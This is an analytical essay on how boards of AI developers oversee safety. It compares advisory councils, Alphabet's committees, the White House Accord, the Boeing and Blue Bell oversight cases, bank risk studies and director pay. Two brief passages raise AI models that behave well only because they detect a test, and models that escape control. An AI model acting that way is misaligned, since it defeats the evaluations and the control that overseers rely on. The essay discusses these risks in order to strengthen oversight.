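| Google's council | 8 | None announced | Advice | Closed after nine days in 2019 |
| Axon's AI and policing ethics board | 11 | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | Advice | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 22 in 2023 | Reportedly six figures | Binding decisions on Facebook and Instagram content | Operating in 2023 |

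Axon's board normally met twice a year, so a member who attended both meetings earned $15,000. Nine members resigned after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. A public resignation can embarrass a company, but members who resign can no longer object to its next project. Axon replaced the board with a council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

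A company can make a separate organisation's decisions legally binding by signing a contract that commits it to follow them. Schuett and colleagues point out that if the company breaks this commitment, the worst legal consequence is liability under the contract. They expect few companies to accept even that liability.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust funds a company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and have a committee that selects new members. These arrangements give members quite strong protection when they overrule Meta.

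But the board makes binding decisions about posts, not about AI models. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring a post when the board orders it to, but it could lose far more by holding back a model, and competitors could get ahead. Meta's willingness to obey outsiders on content is therefore weak evidence that it would accept the same arrangement for AI safety.

### Alphabet's directors and their committees

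Alphabet's board has the legal authority that Google's advisers lacked. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten nominees, seven of them independent. The others are the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The independent nominees have plenty of scientific and financial experience, but none has made a career in AI safety. They include the chair, John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering at the California Institute of Technology.

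Alphabet has no trouble keeping its directors. By 2026 its seven independent directors had a median tenure of about ten years, compared with 6.1 across US public companies. Two of them, the venture capitalists John Doerr and Ram Shriram, joined in the 1990s. Long service helps directors understand a complicated business, though it can make them reluctant to challenge people they have worked with for decades.

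Alphabet's directors also have a financial stake in the company. As is ordinary for a large company, Alphabet requires them to own a minimum amount of its stock, and its Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee recommends their fees and equity awards to the full board.

Alphabet's directors share responsibility for AI. In 2024 the Audit and Compliance Committee gave the board regular reports on AI, according to Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024). In October 2025 Alphabet moved legal, policy, reputational and operational risks to a new Risk and Compliance Committee, while the Audit Committee kept financial matters and the reliability of the company's infrastructure. Hennessy told shareholders that the whole board was overseeing responsible AI development with management.

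The new committee's three independent members are Roger Ferguson and Marty Chávez, who both work in investment, and Robin Washington, a senior executive at the software company Salesforce. Its charter, Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee*, gives it full access to the company's records, facilities and employees. It can also choose its own advisers without asking managers and hire them at Alphabet's expense. Anthropic has published no comparable powers for its safety and risk committee, and Zico Kolter's guaranteed access at OpenAI depends more on what managers tell the board.

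Alphabet's committee therefore has strong powers to investigate, but no clear duty to use them on AI. Its charter does not mention AI, and it excludes risks that the full board oversees directly, which could include the development of AI models. The charter also does not give the committee a right to approve releases, so if its members found that a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the rest of the board to act.

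ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, backed a shareholder proposal to clarify responsibility for AI at Alphabet by adding oversight of responsible AI development, including risks to human rights, to the Audit Committee's charter. ICCR objected that Alphabet had removed wording on human and civil rights from that charter. Unlike the whole board, a named committee would have to set aside time for AI, and shareholders would know which directors to question. The case for leaving AI to the whole board is that nearly all of Alphabet's products use it.

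Shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the proposal at the meeting on 5 June 2026. The table shows the results for the AI proposals, calculated from the vote counts in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), excluding abstentions.

| Shareholder proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.3% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Board oversight of AI | 3.7% |
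| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% |

Page and Brin hold most of Alphabet's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, so a proposal they oppose has little chance. But their voting power doesn't fully explain why the proposal on board oversight of AI received only 461 million votes. At the same meeting, a proposal for equal shareholder voting received about eight times as many, 3.85 billion, presumably nearly all from outside investors, because the founders would lose power under it. Most investors who were willing to vote against the founders' interests therefore did not support the AI proposal.

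Some shareholders may have thought that Alphabet's October reorganisation was enough, or preferred not to tell directors how to divide their work. Requests for a report, which are easier for investors to support, did better. Shareholders put little pressure on the board to recruit AI safety specialists. They re-elected all ten directors, and even Hennessy, who had the most votes against him, received 85%.

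### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and controls a majority of shareholder votes. No shareholder proposal on AI can pass unless he supports it, and he can replace outside directors who resist him. Meta's directors still have legal duties to the company and its other shareholders, and they can ask hard questions or resign. But they have less protection in one respect than the DeepMind Health reviewers had, because directors normally have to keep board information confidential.

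Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation (the state's version of a PBC) with a public mission. Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment each year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. State records show that xAI gave up its benefit corporation status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cited a CNBC report. At the time, Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI over OpenAI's charitable mission.

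The public probably lost mainly the annual report, since the duty to balance profit against other aims is so hard to enforce. But the change shows that the status offers little protection when nobody outside the owner's control can defend it. At OpenAI, an executive who wanted to abandon the mission would have to get past the Foundation's directors and two attorneys general.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Its AI models are therefore one responsibility among several for a board that also oversees rockets and satellites. SpaceX's outside directors have not had a public safety mandate like the one OpenAI gives its committee, and the first specific commitment on how they will oversee AI came from an agreement with the White House.

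### What the White House Accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI, alongside executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

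The document is one page long and has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers of control. Managers monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from both groups and makes sure managers fix the problems.

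That last step could be useful even without a veto. It would give a safety team that finds a serious fault a route to directors who do not run the product. Those directors could not then easily claim that nobody had told them, and under the duty of oversight in Delaware law, knowingly ignoring such a report would put them in more legal danger than never receiving it.

But the accord does not explain how the committee should work or what it must do after a bad audit. It does not require committee members to understand AI, and it does not define "independent", so a listed company could apply its stock exchange's rules. The company also chooses and pays its auditor and need not publish the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common testing method, although they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

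Some signatories could meet the board requirement without recruiting anyone. Alphabet could designate its Risk and Compliance Committee, whose members are all independent under Nasdaq's rules. Anthropic has a committee of two outside directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already does much of this work, though it belongs to the Foundation's board, not the board of the business. The accord may make more difference at Meta and SpaceX, where founders have the strongest control, but those founders can influence who sits on the committee.

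Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said that boards would review the auditors' reports independently, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The accord leaves open the possibility that its steps will become law. For now, enforcement depends on political pressure and the companies' wish to keep their word. In October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave the new federal AI task force a role in enforcing the accord.

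The task force began following up on 3 December, when its members met representatives of all six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and announced the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

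If a company hires its auditor at the end of December, the committee could have at most a month of outside work to examine at its first meeting, so its members would mostly be reviewing managers' plans. The meeting could still be useful if they decided which test results they must see before a release and whether the auditor can report to them without managers present.

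## Boeing and the banks: independent boards that missed serious risks

The companies that signed the White House Accord can meet its board requirement with directors who pass a stock exchange's test of independence. Nearly all of Boeing's directors passed that test when two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Independent directors also sat on the boards of the banks that took heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis. Both industries have much longer records than frontier AI, and they show that independence achieves little when directors don't hear about a danger or don't think it is their job to ask about it.

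### A well-regarded board with no safety committee

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. In both cases, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that relied on one sensor at a time, and the software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Boeing's *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2019), issued five days after the second crash, listed 13 nominees for the board. Twelve were independent, and the other was Dennis Muilenburg, the chairman and chief executive. Average attendance at board and committee meetings in 2018 was 97.6%. The independent directors met without managers after every regular board meeting, and directors visited several Boeing factories each year.

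Nine of the nominees had run global public companies, eight had worked in highly regulated industries and four had in-depth aerospace expertise. The committee that chose them looked for experience in ten areas, including manufacturing, risk management, marketing and public policy, but not safety. Another independent director brought the one new nominee, former UN ambassador Nikki Haley, to the committee's attention.

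The sitting directors served on committees for audit, finance, pay, nominations and special programmes, none of which was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk but concentrated on financial and compliance risks. The directors apparently left safety to Boeing's engineers and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft.

Shareholders later sued the directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn's September 2021 ruling described what the board had heard after the first crash. Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about the crash a week after it happened. They held their first call about it on 23 November, almost four weeks after the crash, and attendance was optional. Managers told them that the aircraft was safe and pointed to possible mistakes by the airline's pilots and maintenance staff. In February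 2019, the month before the second crash, the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had finished theirs.

Because Boeing had asked the judge to dismiss the case before trial, she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. But the shareholders had taken much of their account from Boeing's own board papers, so the dates and agendas are fairly reliable. Claims about what individual directors privately believed are much less certain.

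### What courts require of a board

Zurn applied a standard from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a June 2019 decision about Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest US ice cream makers. A 2015 listeria outbreak in its products killed three people and led to a total recall that almost bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). A shareholder claimed the directors had breached their duty of oversight.

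The lower court had dismissed the claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder was really complaining that they had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed because those controls operated below the board. According to the complaint, the directors had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to tell them about serious problems. Managers had received worrying test results that the directors never discussed. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court did not accept nominal compliance as evidence that the board itself was monitoring safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains.

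The court also doubted the independence of one of the directors who would have decided whether Blue Bell should sue its chief executive. That director owed his career at the company to the chief executive's family, which had also helped get a college building named after him.

To apply the lessons of *Marchand*, an AI developer's directors should make a committee responsible for model safety, put the subject on the agenda regularly, keep minutes of the discussion, and require managers to report serious problems. Boeing gave the shareholders more than 600,000 pages of documents before they filed their complaint. Because those pages contained no sign of regular safety discussions, Zurn inferred that there had been none.

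These requirements are modest. Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) stresses that plaintiffs must still prove bad faith, and Jones Day saw no "sea change" in the duty. A board could satisfy the courts with a committee that meets on schedule and receives bland, misleading reports, as long as its members don't realise they are being misled.

The Boeing shareholders cleared this first obstacle. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) count the ruling among several in which a product safety disaster exposed independent directors to possible personal liability. Zurn found it significant that David Calhoun, the lead independent director, had publicly claimed that the board met very quickly after the first crash, although the documents showed otherwise. But neither the Boeing case nor the Blue Bell case went to trial. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million in November 2021,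 and their insurers paid.

Courts have been less willing to hold directors responsible for commercial risks that involve no breach of a specific safety law. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages, because judging business risk was the board's job. Directors of an AI developer could expect similar leniency if a model caused harm that no regulation covered, although a judge might see model safety as closer to food safety than to mortgage lending.

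### How Boeing changed its board

Boeing began its reforms long before the ruling. In April 2019 it appointed independent directors to a temporary committee on how it designed and developed aircraft. That August it created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee and amended its *Corporate Governance Principles* (2019) to include safety in the experience it seeks in directors. In October the board removed Muilenburg as chairman and announced that it would recruit a director with "deep safety experience" (Boeing, 2019). It chose Admiral John Richardson, who had led the US Navy and, before that, its nuclear reactor programme.

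The table compares the board before and after these changes. The 2020 independence figure comes from Boeing's *Withdrawal of Nominee for Election as Director*.

| | March 2019 | By April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent nominees | 12 of 13 (92%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Chair | The chief executive | Larry Kellner, an independent director |
| Permanent committee on aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
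| Safety experience among the criteria for directors | No | Yes |

The share of independent directors did not change. Boeing evidently concluded that it had lacked a safety committee, a separate chair and directors who knew about safety, none of which required a more independent board.

In December 2019 the board chose Calhoun, a director for ten years, to replace Muilenburg as chief executive. Calhoun had passed the usual tests of independence, as Fidji Simo did at OpenAI before she joined its management. His appointment put a member of the board that had missed the problem in charge of the company, reporting to the new safety committee.

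The 2021 settlement turned some of these reforms into commitments. Boeing agreed to add another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, and to have at least three such directors. It also agreed to keep the chair and chief executive roles separate and to report publicly on safety each year. For at least five years, employees who did certification work for the FAA would have an ombudsperson, a neutral official to whom they could take concerns without going through their managers.

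In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. A month later, experts convened by the FAA reported that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its workforce had very different views of the company's safety culture. Boeing had by then had a safety committee and a specialist director for more than four years, but they had not ensured that problems on the factory floor reached people who would fix them. The accident does not prove that the new committee was useless, since nobody died and the cause was different from that of the earlier crashes.

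### Strong risk managers at banks

Boeing is a single case, but dozens of banks faced the same financial crisis with differently organised boards and risk departments, so researchers can compare them. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time and is now a trustee of Anthropic's trust, observed that senior managers at some firms had not realised how exposed their firms were to risky mortgages through complex securities and other indirect holdings.

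Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether banks did better if they gave their risk managers more power. They studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They scored each bank on six features for every year from 1994 to 2009.

Four of these features concerned the chief risk officer, who is responsible for risk across the whole bank. Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two features were whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance and whether the committee met more often than the average bank's. The researchers then combined the six statistically into a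 single index.

The main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Across the sample, this was 4.7%. The table shows the estimated effect of an index one standard deviation higher, a measure of how much banks differ from one another.

| Comparison | Difference in tail risk |
|---|---|
| Between banks during the crisis, 2007 and 2008, by strength of risk management in 2005 and 2006 | 10.6% lower |
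| Between banks, 1995 to 2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995 to 2010 | 13.2% lower |

These percentages are proportions of the loss itself, so the largest estimate would reduce the average loss from 4.7% to about 4.1%. That is a useful improvement, but most of the loss would remain. Banks with stronger risk management before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

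A cautious bank might choose safer investments and also hire a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer would deserve less of the credit for the bank's lower risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting cultural differences, but a bank could still become more cautious and change both its investments and its risk management at once. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such shifts could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. It is also unclear how the risk managers helped. Banks with strong risk management seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled more fully for bank size.

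Many chief risk officers had little standing in their banks. Banks in the sample had one in 81% of the yearly observations, but the officer was an executive in only 40% and among the bank's five best-paid people in 21%. The financial crisis happened even though every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008.

Banks did not reliably improve after bad experiences, either. Those whose share prices fell most in 1998, when Russia's default shook financial markets, had weaker risk management than other banks over the next decade and did not strengthen it any faster. An incident gives directors a reason to demand changes, but directors cannot assume that managers will make changes unprompted.

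### Why experts may not restrain risk

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a larger share of independent directors tended to have stronger risk management, which is some evidence for independence. The link disappeared when they looked at changes within each bank, perhaps because that share rarely changed much. Banks with a larger share of directors experienced in finance had weaker risk management, and this also held within banks. Ellul and Yerramilli suggest that banks build strong controls when their directors lack expertise. If so, a board that recruits an expert may be tempted to spend less on the staff who would tell that expert what is happening.

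In their 2014 study of US banks, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, Minton, Taillard and Williamson found that banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had chosen compliant experts. They think the directors understood the risks and supported them because taking more risk seemed good for shareholders at the time.

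Expertise helps directors pursue whatever goal they already have. A banker who joins a bank's board to increase its value may see profit in a risk that an outsider would see only as dangerous. AI specialists could be similarly tolerant of risk if they share managers' belief that the company must stay ahead, or if they are so used to a model's known faults that these no longer alarm them. A developer should therefore ask candidates when they would refuse to release a model, as well as whether they understand how it works.

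In a 2012 study of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, Erkens, Hung and Matos found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns during the financial crisis. This was partly because they raised more new capital, which protected lenders at existing shareholders' expense. The independent directors may therefore have made their firms safer. Share returns are a poor measure of how well directors protect people other than shareholders.

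### What a safety director needs besides independence

Managers at Boeing and Blue Bell knew about warning signs that their directors were unaware of. An AI developer could reduce this danger by having its head of safety report directly to the board's safety committee and meet with it without the chief executive present. The committee should also have to agree before anyone dismisses the head of safety or cuts their pay, since someone who depends entirely on the chief executive has a strong reason to soften bad news.

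Directors need time to read and question the information they receive. The banks' risk committees met an average of 5.4 times a year. An AI developer's safety committee needs extra meetings tied to training and release decisions. It also needs its own staff to examine test results, trace complaints and check whether managers have fixed a fault. Boeing's ombudsperson gave some employees another way to raise concerns, but directors still need their own staff to follow up on those concerns.

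Boeing's board needed someone who knew enough to ask what would happen if the sensor failed and to recognise an inadequate answer, though its directors did not have to be able to design an aircraft. On an AI developer's board, the equivalent director would ask whether a model had behaved well in a test because it was safe or because it had detected that it was being tested. That director would also need the confidence to repeat the question if an eminent researcher dismissed it.

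Directors then need a sanction they can realistically use. Boeing's board could have dismissed Muilenburg at any time, but it waited until nine months after the second crash. Dismissal is too drastic a response to an incomplete safety report, and it went badly for OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's safety committee can refuse to approve a release until the evidence improves, which is easier to justify and reverse than a dismissal.

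### Limits of the comparison

The Boeing and Blue Bell cases are well known because the companies' controls failed. If an independent director quietly persuades a company to fix a dangerous product, there may be no accident, lawsuit or published ruling. The court cases therefore show how boards fail but not how often independent directors prevent disasters. The bank studies avoid part of this problem by including banks that did well in the crisis, but they measure financial losses, which are a poor guide to harm to outsiders.

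Aviation and banking also have regulators who inspect companies and can stop some of their activities. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. It could make that estimate because aircraft fly a known number of hours and investigators publish the causes of crashes. Frontier AI has no comparable record for estimating the chance that a model will escape control, and its developers do much of the testing themselves.

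An AI developer's directors therefore have fewer outside checks to rely on than Boeing's did, and weaker evidence for delaying a product. After the first crash, Boeing's board had 19 weeks to act before the second. Directors overseeing a new model may have to act on a disputed test result before any accident has happened.

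## How pay affects whom a board attracts and how they act

A director who votes to hold back a product before any accident has happened accepts a definite cost to avoid an uncertain harm. How the company pays its directors affects how much of that cost they bear personally and who can afford to take the job.

### Four ways to pay a director

| Arrangement | Example | Who can afford to serve | What opposing managers can cost | What resigning costs |
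|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | OpenAI's outside directors before 2024 | People with wealth, or with an employer who gives them time | No pay, but perhaps friendships and future work | No pay |
| Cash only | Anthropic's trustees | Almost anyone with time | The fee, if the person loses the seat | Future fees |
| Cash and yearly stock | Anthropic's directors | Anyone who can manage on the cash part | Some of the value of their shares, and perhaps the seat | Future fees and usually any undelivered stock |
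| Large holding of early shares | Directors who joined a successful company early | People the company knew or hired when it was small | Possibly much of their wealth | Little, if they already own the shares |

Unpaid directors can oppose managers or resign without losing any income. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that directors' reputations as good supervisors are most believable when their fees are small. The main obstacle to serving unpaid is the time it takes. Yermack suggested in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (2002) that a conscientious outside director may spend about 250 hours a year on a company's business, which is more than six weeks of full-time work. A retired executive can work those hours unpaid more easily than a safety researcher who needs the income.

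Charities commonly rely on unpaid directors, and OpenAI once did too. Its outside directors had no fees or shares at stake when they dismissed its chief executive in 2023. DeepMind Health's reviewers also began as volunteers, but some of them could not keep up the work unpaid, and the company started paying them. Neither case isolates the effect of pay. OpenAI replaced most of its board and enlarged it at about the time it introduced fees, so comparing its unpaid and paid boards provides little evidence about that effect.

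A cash fee widens the choice of candidates, but it also gives directors income they would lose by resigning. If they are paid in stock as well, resigning in protest usually means giving up shares that the company has promised but not yet delivered. A director who already owns early shares can resign and keep them, but a public warning about the company's safety would still reduce their value.

### What a safety delay would cost

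Suppose Anthropic's directors delay a new model to repair its safeguards, and the share price falls 10% from the offering price of $83. The table shows what several people would lose. The options in the last row are hypothetical, with the terms Anthropic gave its finance chief in February 2026.

| Person | Value before the delay | Loss | Loss as a share of a director's $425,000 yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
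| Trustee paid only in cash | No shares | $0 | 0% |
| Director with one yearly stock award | $325,000 | $32,500 | 8% |
| Director with a larger holding | $1 million | $100,000 | 24% |
| Director with 10,000 options to buy at $17.66 | $653,400 | $83,000 | 20% |

The director with $1 million in shares would lose as much as Anthropic pays in cash for a year's service. The options lose 13% of their value when the share price falls by 10%, because the price at which the director can buy the shares stays the same. Options therefore make directors more sensitive to a delay than shares of equal value do.

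These are losses on paper, and a director who has not sold loses nothing if the price recovers once the model is out. Shares also give directors a reason to avoid accidents, since an accident could reduce the price much further than a delay would. If a delay would lower the price by 10% and a serious incident would lower it by 50%, a director who cared only about the value of the shares would prefer to delay when the chance of an incident was above 20%.

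It is dangerous for a director to think only of the share price when the possible harm is very large, because shareholders cannot lose more than the value of their shares, however many people the company hurts. Such a director would prefer a 5% chance of a catastrophe that destroyed the company to a delay that cut its value by 10%, but few people outside the company would.

Paying trustees in cash does not remove the pressure, because a trustee may want to keep the seat. Suppose that opposing a release makes a trustee 8 percentage points more likely to lose next year's $400,000 fee. The expected loss is $32,000, almost the same as the loss to the director with one stock award. If the trustee would lose three years of fees instead of one, an increase of less than 3 percentage points would produce the same expected loss. Directors with stock face both losses, since they can also lose their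 seats.

### Evidence that money changes what directors do

Even small payments seem to affect whether directors attend meetings. In *Do directors perform for pay?*, Adams and Ferreira (2008) studied board attendance at listed companies from 1996 to 2003, when many paid directors a fee for each meeting. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee was higher, although it averaged only about $1,000, a tiny part of a typical director's wealth.

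Adams and Ferreira also studied banks, whose regulators strongly urge directors to attend board meetings. In *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings* (2008), they found that bank directors appeared to have worse attendance than directors of nonfinancial companies. Poor attendance did not make a director more likely to leave the board. An AI developer should therefore not assume that a serious subject, or a regulator's interest in it, is enough to make directors do the work.

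Most companies have since dropped meeting fees. *Boards Strike Meeting Fees Amid Rising Workloads*, by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reports that only 10% of 1,400 companies still pay directors for each board meeting, although some of those have considered raising the fee to attract directors who understand AI or cybersecurity. A fee for each meeting would suit a safety committee whose workload jumps before a release or after an incident. But it rewards directors for attending, whether or not they ask difficult questions.

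Yermack studied what directors gain and lose by following 734 outside directors for up to five years after they joined Fortune 500 boards between 1994 and 1996. He recorded their yearly retainers, the growth in the value of their stock and options, whether they left, and how many other boards they joined. The average retainer was $69,435, of which 62% was stock or options.

The median director's holding grew from $21,000 to $375,000 over that period. Among directors who stayed throughout, about 8% received more than $1 million from their retainers and the later growth in their value, and four received more than $20 million. Michael Miles received the most, over $56 million. He joined the board of the computer maker Dell in 1995 and exchanged his cash retainer for extra options. Dell later reduced its awards to directors.

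If a company grows as Dell did, an ordinary pay package can come to dominate a director's finances. In the tenth of companies whose shares did best against the market, 45% of directors received more than $1 million. Directors at the worst performers lost much less in dollars, since an award's value cannot fall below zero. Directors' pay therefore rewarded success more than it punished failure, which is a poor incentive for someone whose job includes preventing rare disasters.

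In the journal version, *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors* (2004), Yermack combined the effects of pay, departures and seats on other boards. A typical swing in a company's performance (one standard deviation) changed an outside director's wealth by about $285,000, roughly four times the average yearly retainer in his earlier draft. This figure measures directors' financial incentives, and Yermack did not test whether those with more at stake made different decisions. His sample also comes from a stock market boom, when companies relied heavily on options.

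Directors were somewhat more likely to leave when their company performed poorly. In a typical year 4.6% left, and a one-standard-deviation fall in the company's returns raised that risk by almost a fifth. The link was strong in a director's first two years and then disappeared, so a new director on a safety committee may be the most exposed to blame for an expensive delay. But Yermack could not tell whether directors had been pushed out or had chosen to go, because companies and the press seldom explain departures.

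Directors were also more likely to leave when the chief executive left, and in the years after. Investors may have blamed the directors and the chief executive for the same failure, or the new chief executive may have wanted new colleagues. Either way, directors who help to remove a chief executive have some reason to worry about losing their seats.

### What a reputation is worth

A good reputation can bring a director other jobs, so the wish to protect it may restrain people whom fees cannot. Yermack estimated that when a company beat the market by one standard deviation two years running, each outside director gained an average of 0.2 extra board seats. He valued a seat held over many years at roughly $1 million, which makes the gain worth about $200,000. But these directors were rewarded for good shareholder returns. A director who prevented an accident by delaying a product might have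 worse returns and no visible success to show for it.

Masulis and Mobbs (2017) found that directors' concern for reputation varied between companies and over time, and significantly influenced important board decisions. According to a 2013 summary of earlier work from UNSW, Masulis's university, directors seemed to care most about their reputations at the largest companies they served. Reputation appeared to matter more to them than simply keeping those prestigious seats and helping the companies grow. This is mildly encouraging for a company as prominent as Anthropic, whose directors would find it hard to recover their reputations after a disaster.

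Evidence from a pay scandal is less encouraging. News emerged in 2006 and 2007 that many companies had backdated executives' stock options to days when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. Ertimur and Maber found that outside directors on the committees responsible for pay received fewer votes and were more likely to leave the companies involved, especially in severe cases, but did not suffer similar penalties on their other boards.

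A director who approved a reckless release might lose that board seat but keep the rest of their career. Damage to reputation is probably a greater threat to a specialist such as Paul Christiano, whose standing depends on other safety researchers who can judge his decisions. At companies where managers control the choice of directors, being known as agreeable may bring more board invitations than a reputation for saying no.

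### The dispute over Tesla directors' pay

In June 2020 a pension fund for Detroit's police and firefighters sued Tesla's outside directors, alleging that they had granted themselves excessive stock options from 2017 to 2020. The parties settled in July 2023. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the settlement in *In re Tesla, Inc. Director Compensation Stockholder Litigation* (2026), in which Chief Justice Collins Seitz described the terms.

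The eleven directors agreed to return cash, stock and options worth $735 million, each in proportion to what they had received. The average was about $67 million. They also gave up all pay for 2021 and 2022, and those still serving gave up their 2023 pay. The fund estimated that the forgone pay would have been worth $184 million. Because the directors settled, no court decided whether the original awards were excessive.

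Such awards can grow quickly in value, as a dispute over the lawyers' fees showed. The options that Tesla's directors returned had an accounting value of $19.9 million when Tesla granted them. At the share price used for the settlement, they were worth $458.6 million to the directors, about 23 times as much. The Supreme Court held that the larger figure did not measure what Tesla gained from cancelling the options. It cut the lawyers' fees from $176 million to $70.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Wins $100 Million Cut in Legal Fees in Board Pay Pact* (2026).

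Companies report directors' stock awards at their value on the grant date. Judging by the Tesla figures, that value can be far less than what a director later stands to lose by opposing a successful chief executive. An AI developer would reveal far more by reporting the value of each director's whole holding every year.

In a separate case, Delaware's Court of Chancery found in 2024 that most of Tesla's directors were not independent enough to negotiate Elon Musk's pay. Some had taken holidays with Musk's family, and others had earned what they called "life-changing" or "dynastic" wealth, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Delaware Chancery Court Orders Recission of Elon Musk Moonshot Grant*. The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award in December 2025 but did not resolve whether the directors were independent, as Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*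 explains.

Wealth from board service threatens directors' independence most when it is large compared with their other wealth and when the person they supervise can influence whether it continues. Larry Ellison, the billionaire co-founder of Oracle, was one of the directors the pension fund sued, and even $67 million would be a minor sum for him. A single limit on directors' shares would therefore affect a billionaire and a professor very differently.

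### Delaware's change to the law on independence

Delaware's 2025 amendment requires courts to presume that directors who meet a stock exchange's independence tests are disinterested, except in decisions to which they are a party. It also applies to most earlier transactions, but not to those already challenged in court by 17 February 2025, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise.

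The Court of Chancery first applied the presumption in June 2026, in a case about Fidelity National Financial, a title insurance company. In Will (2026), *Ayers v. Foley*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will considered a $50 million stock award to the company's founder and chairman, William Foley. The shareholder who sued argued that three directors were too close to Foley to judge the award. The three sat on the boards of other companies he led and had invested alongside him in professional sports teams.

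Will ruled that these ties were not enough, and the claim over Foley's award failed. The shareholder had added up ten years of board fees for two of the directors but had not shown that the money mattered to them, since both were successful professionals. She also held that trivial connections do not become important when there are many of them.

Will treated the directors' own pay differently. Each outside director had received a one-time $100,000 stock award in 2024 and a $20,000 rise in the yearly cash retainer. Will allowed a claim over the directors' pay from 2022 to 2024 to continue against those who had approved it, because the presumption does not protect people who set their own pay. They must show that the pay was fair unless disinterested shareholders have approved it in an informed vote.

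For an AI developer, the most important part of the statute may be its definition of a "material interest", which excludes benefits that go to the company or its stockholders generally (Counsel Stack reproduces the text). When a new model raises the share price, every shareholder gains, so a director's gain from ordinary shares would not normally count. The law addresses interests that set directors apart from shareholders, but people worried about AI safety are often more concerned about the interest the two groups share.

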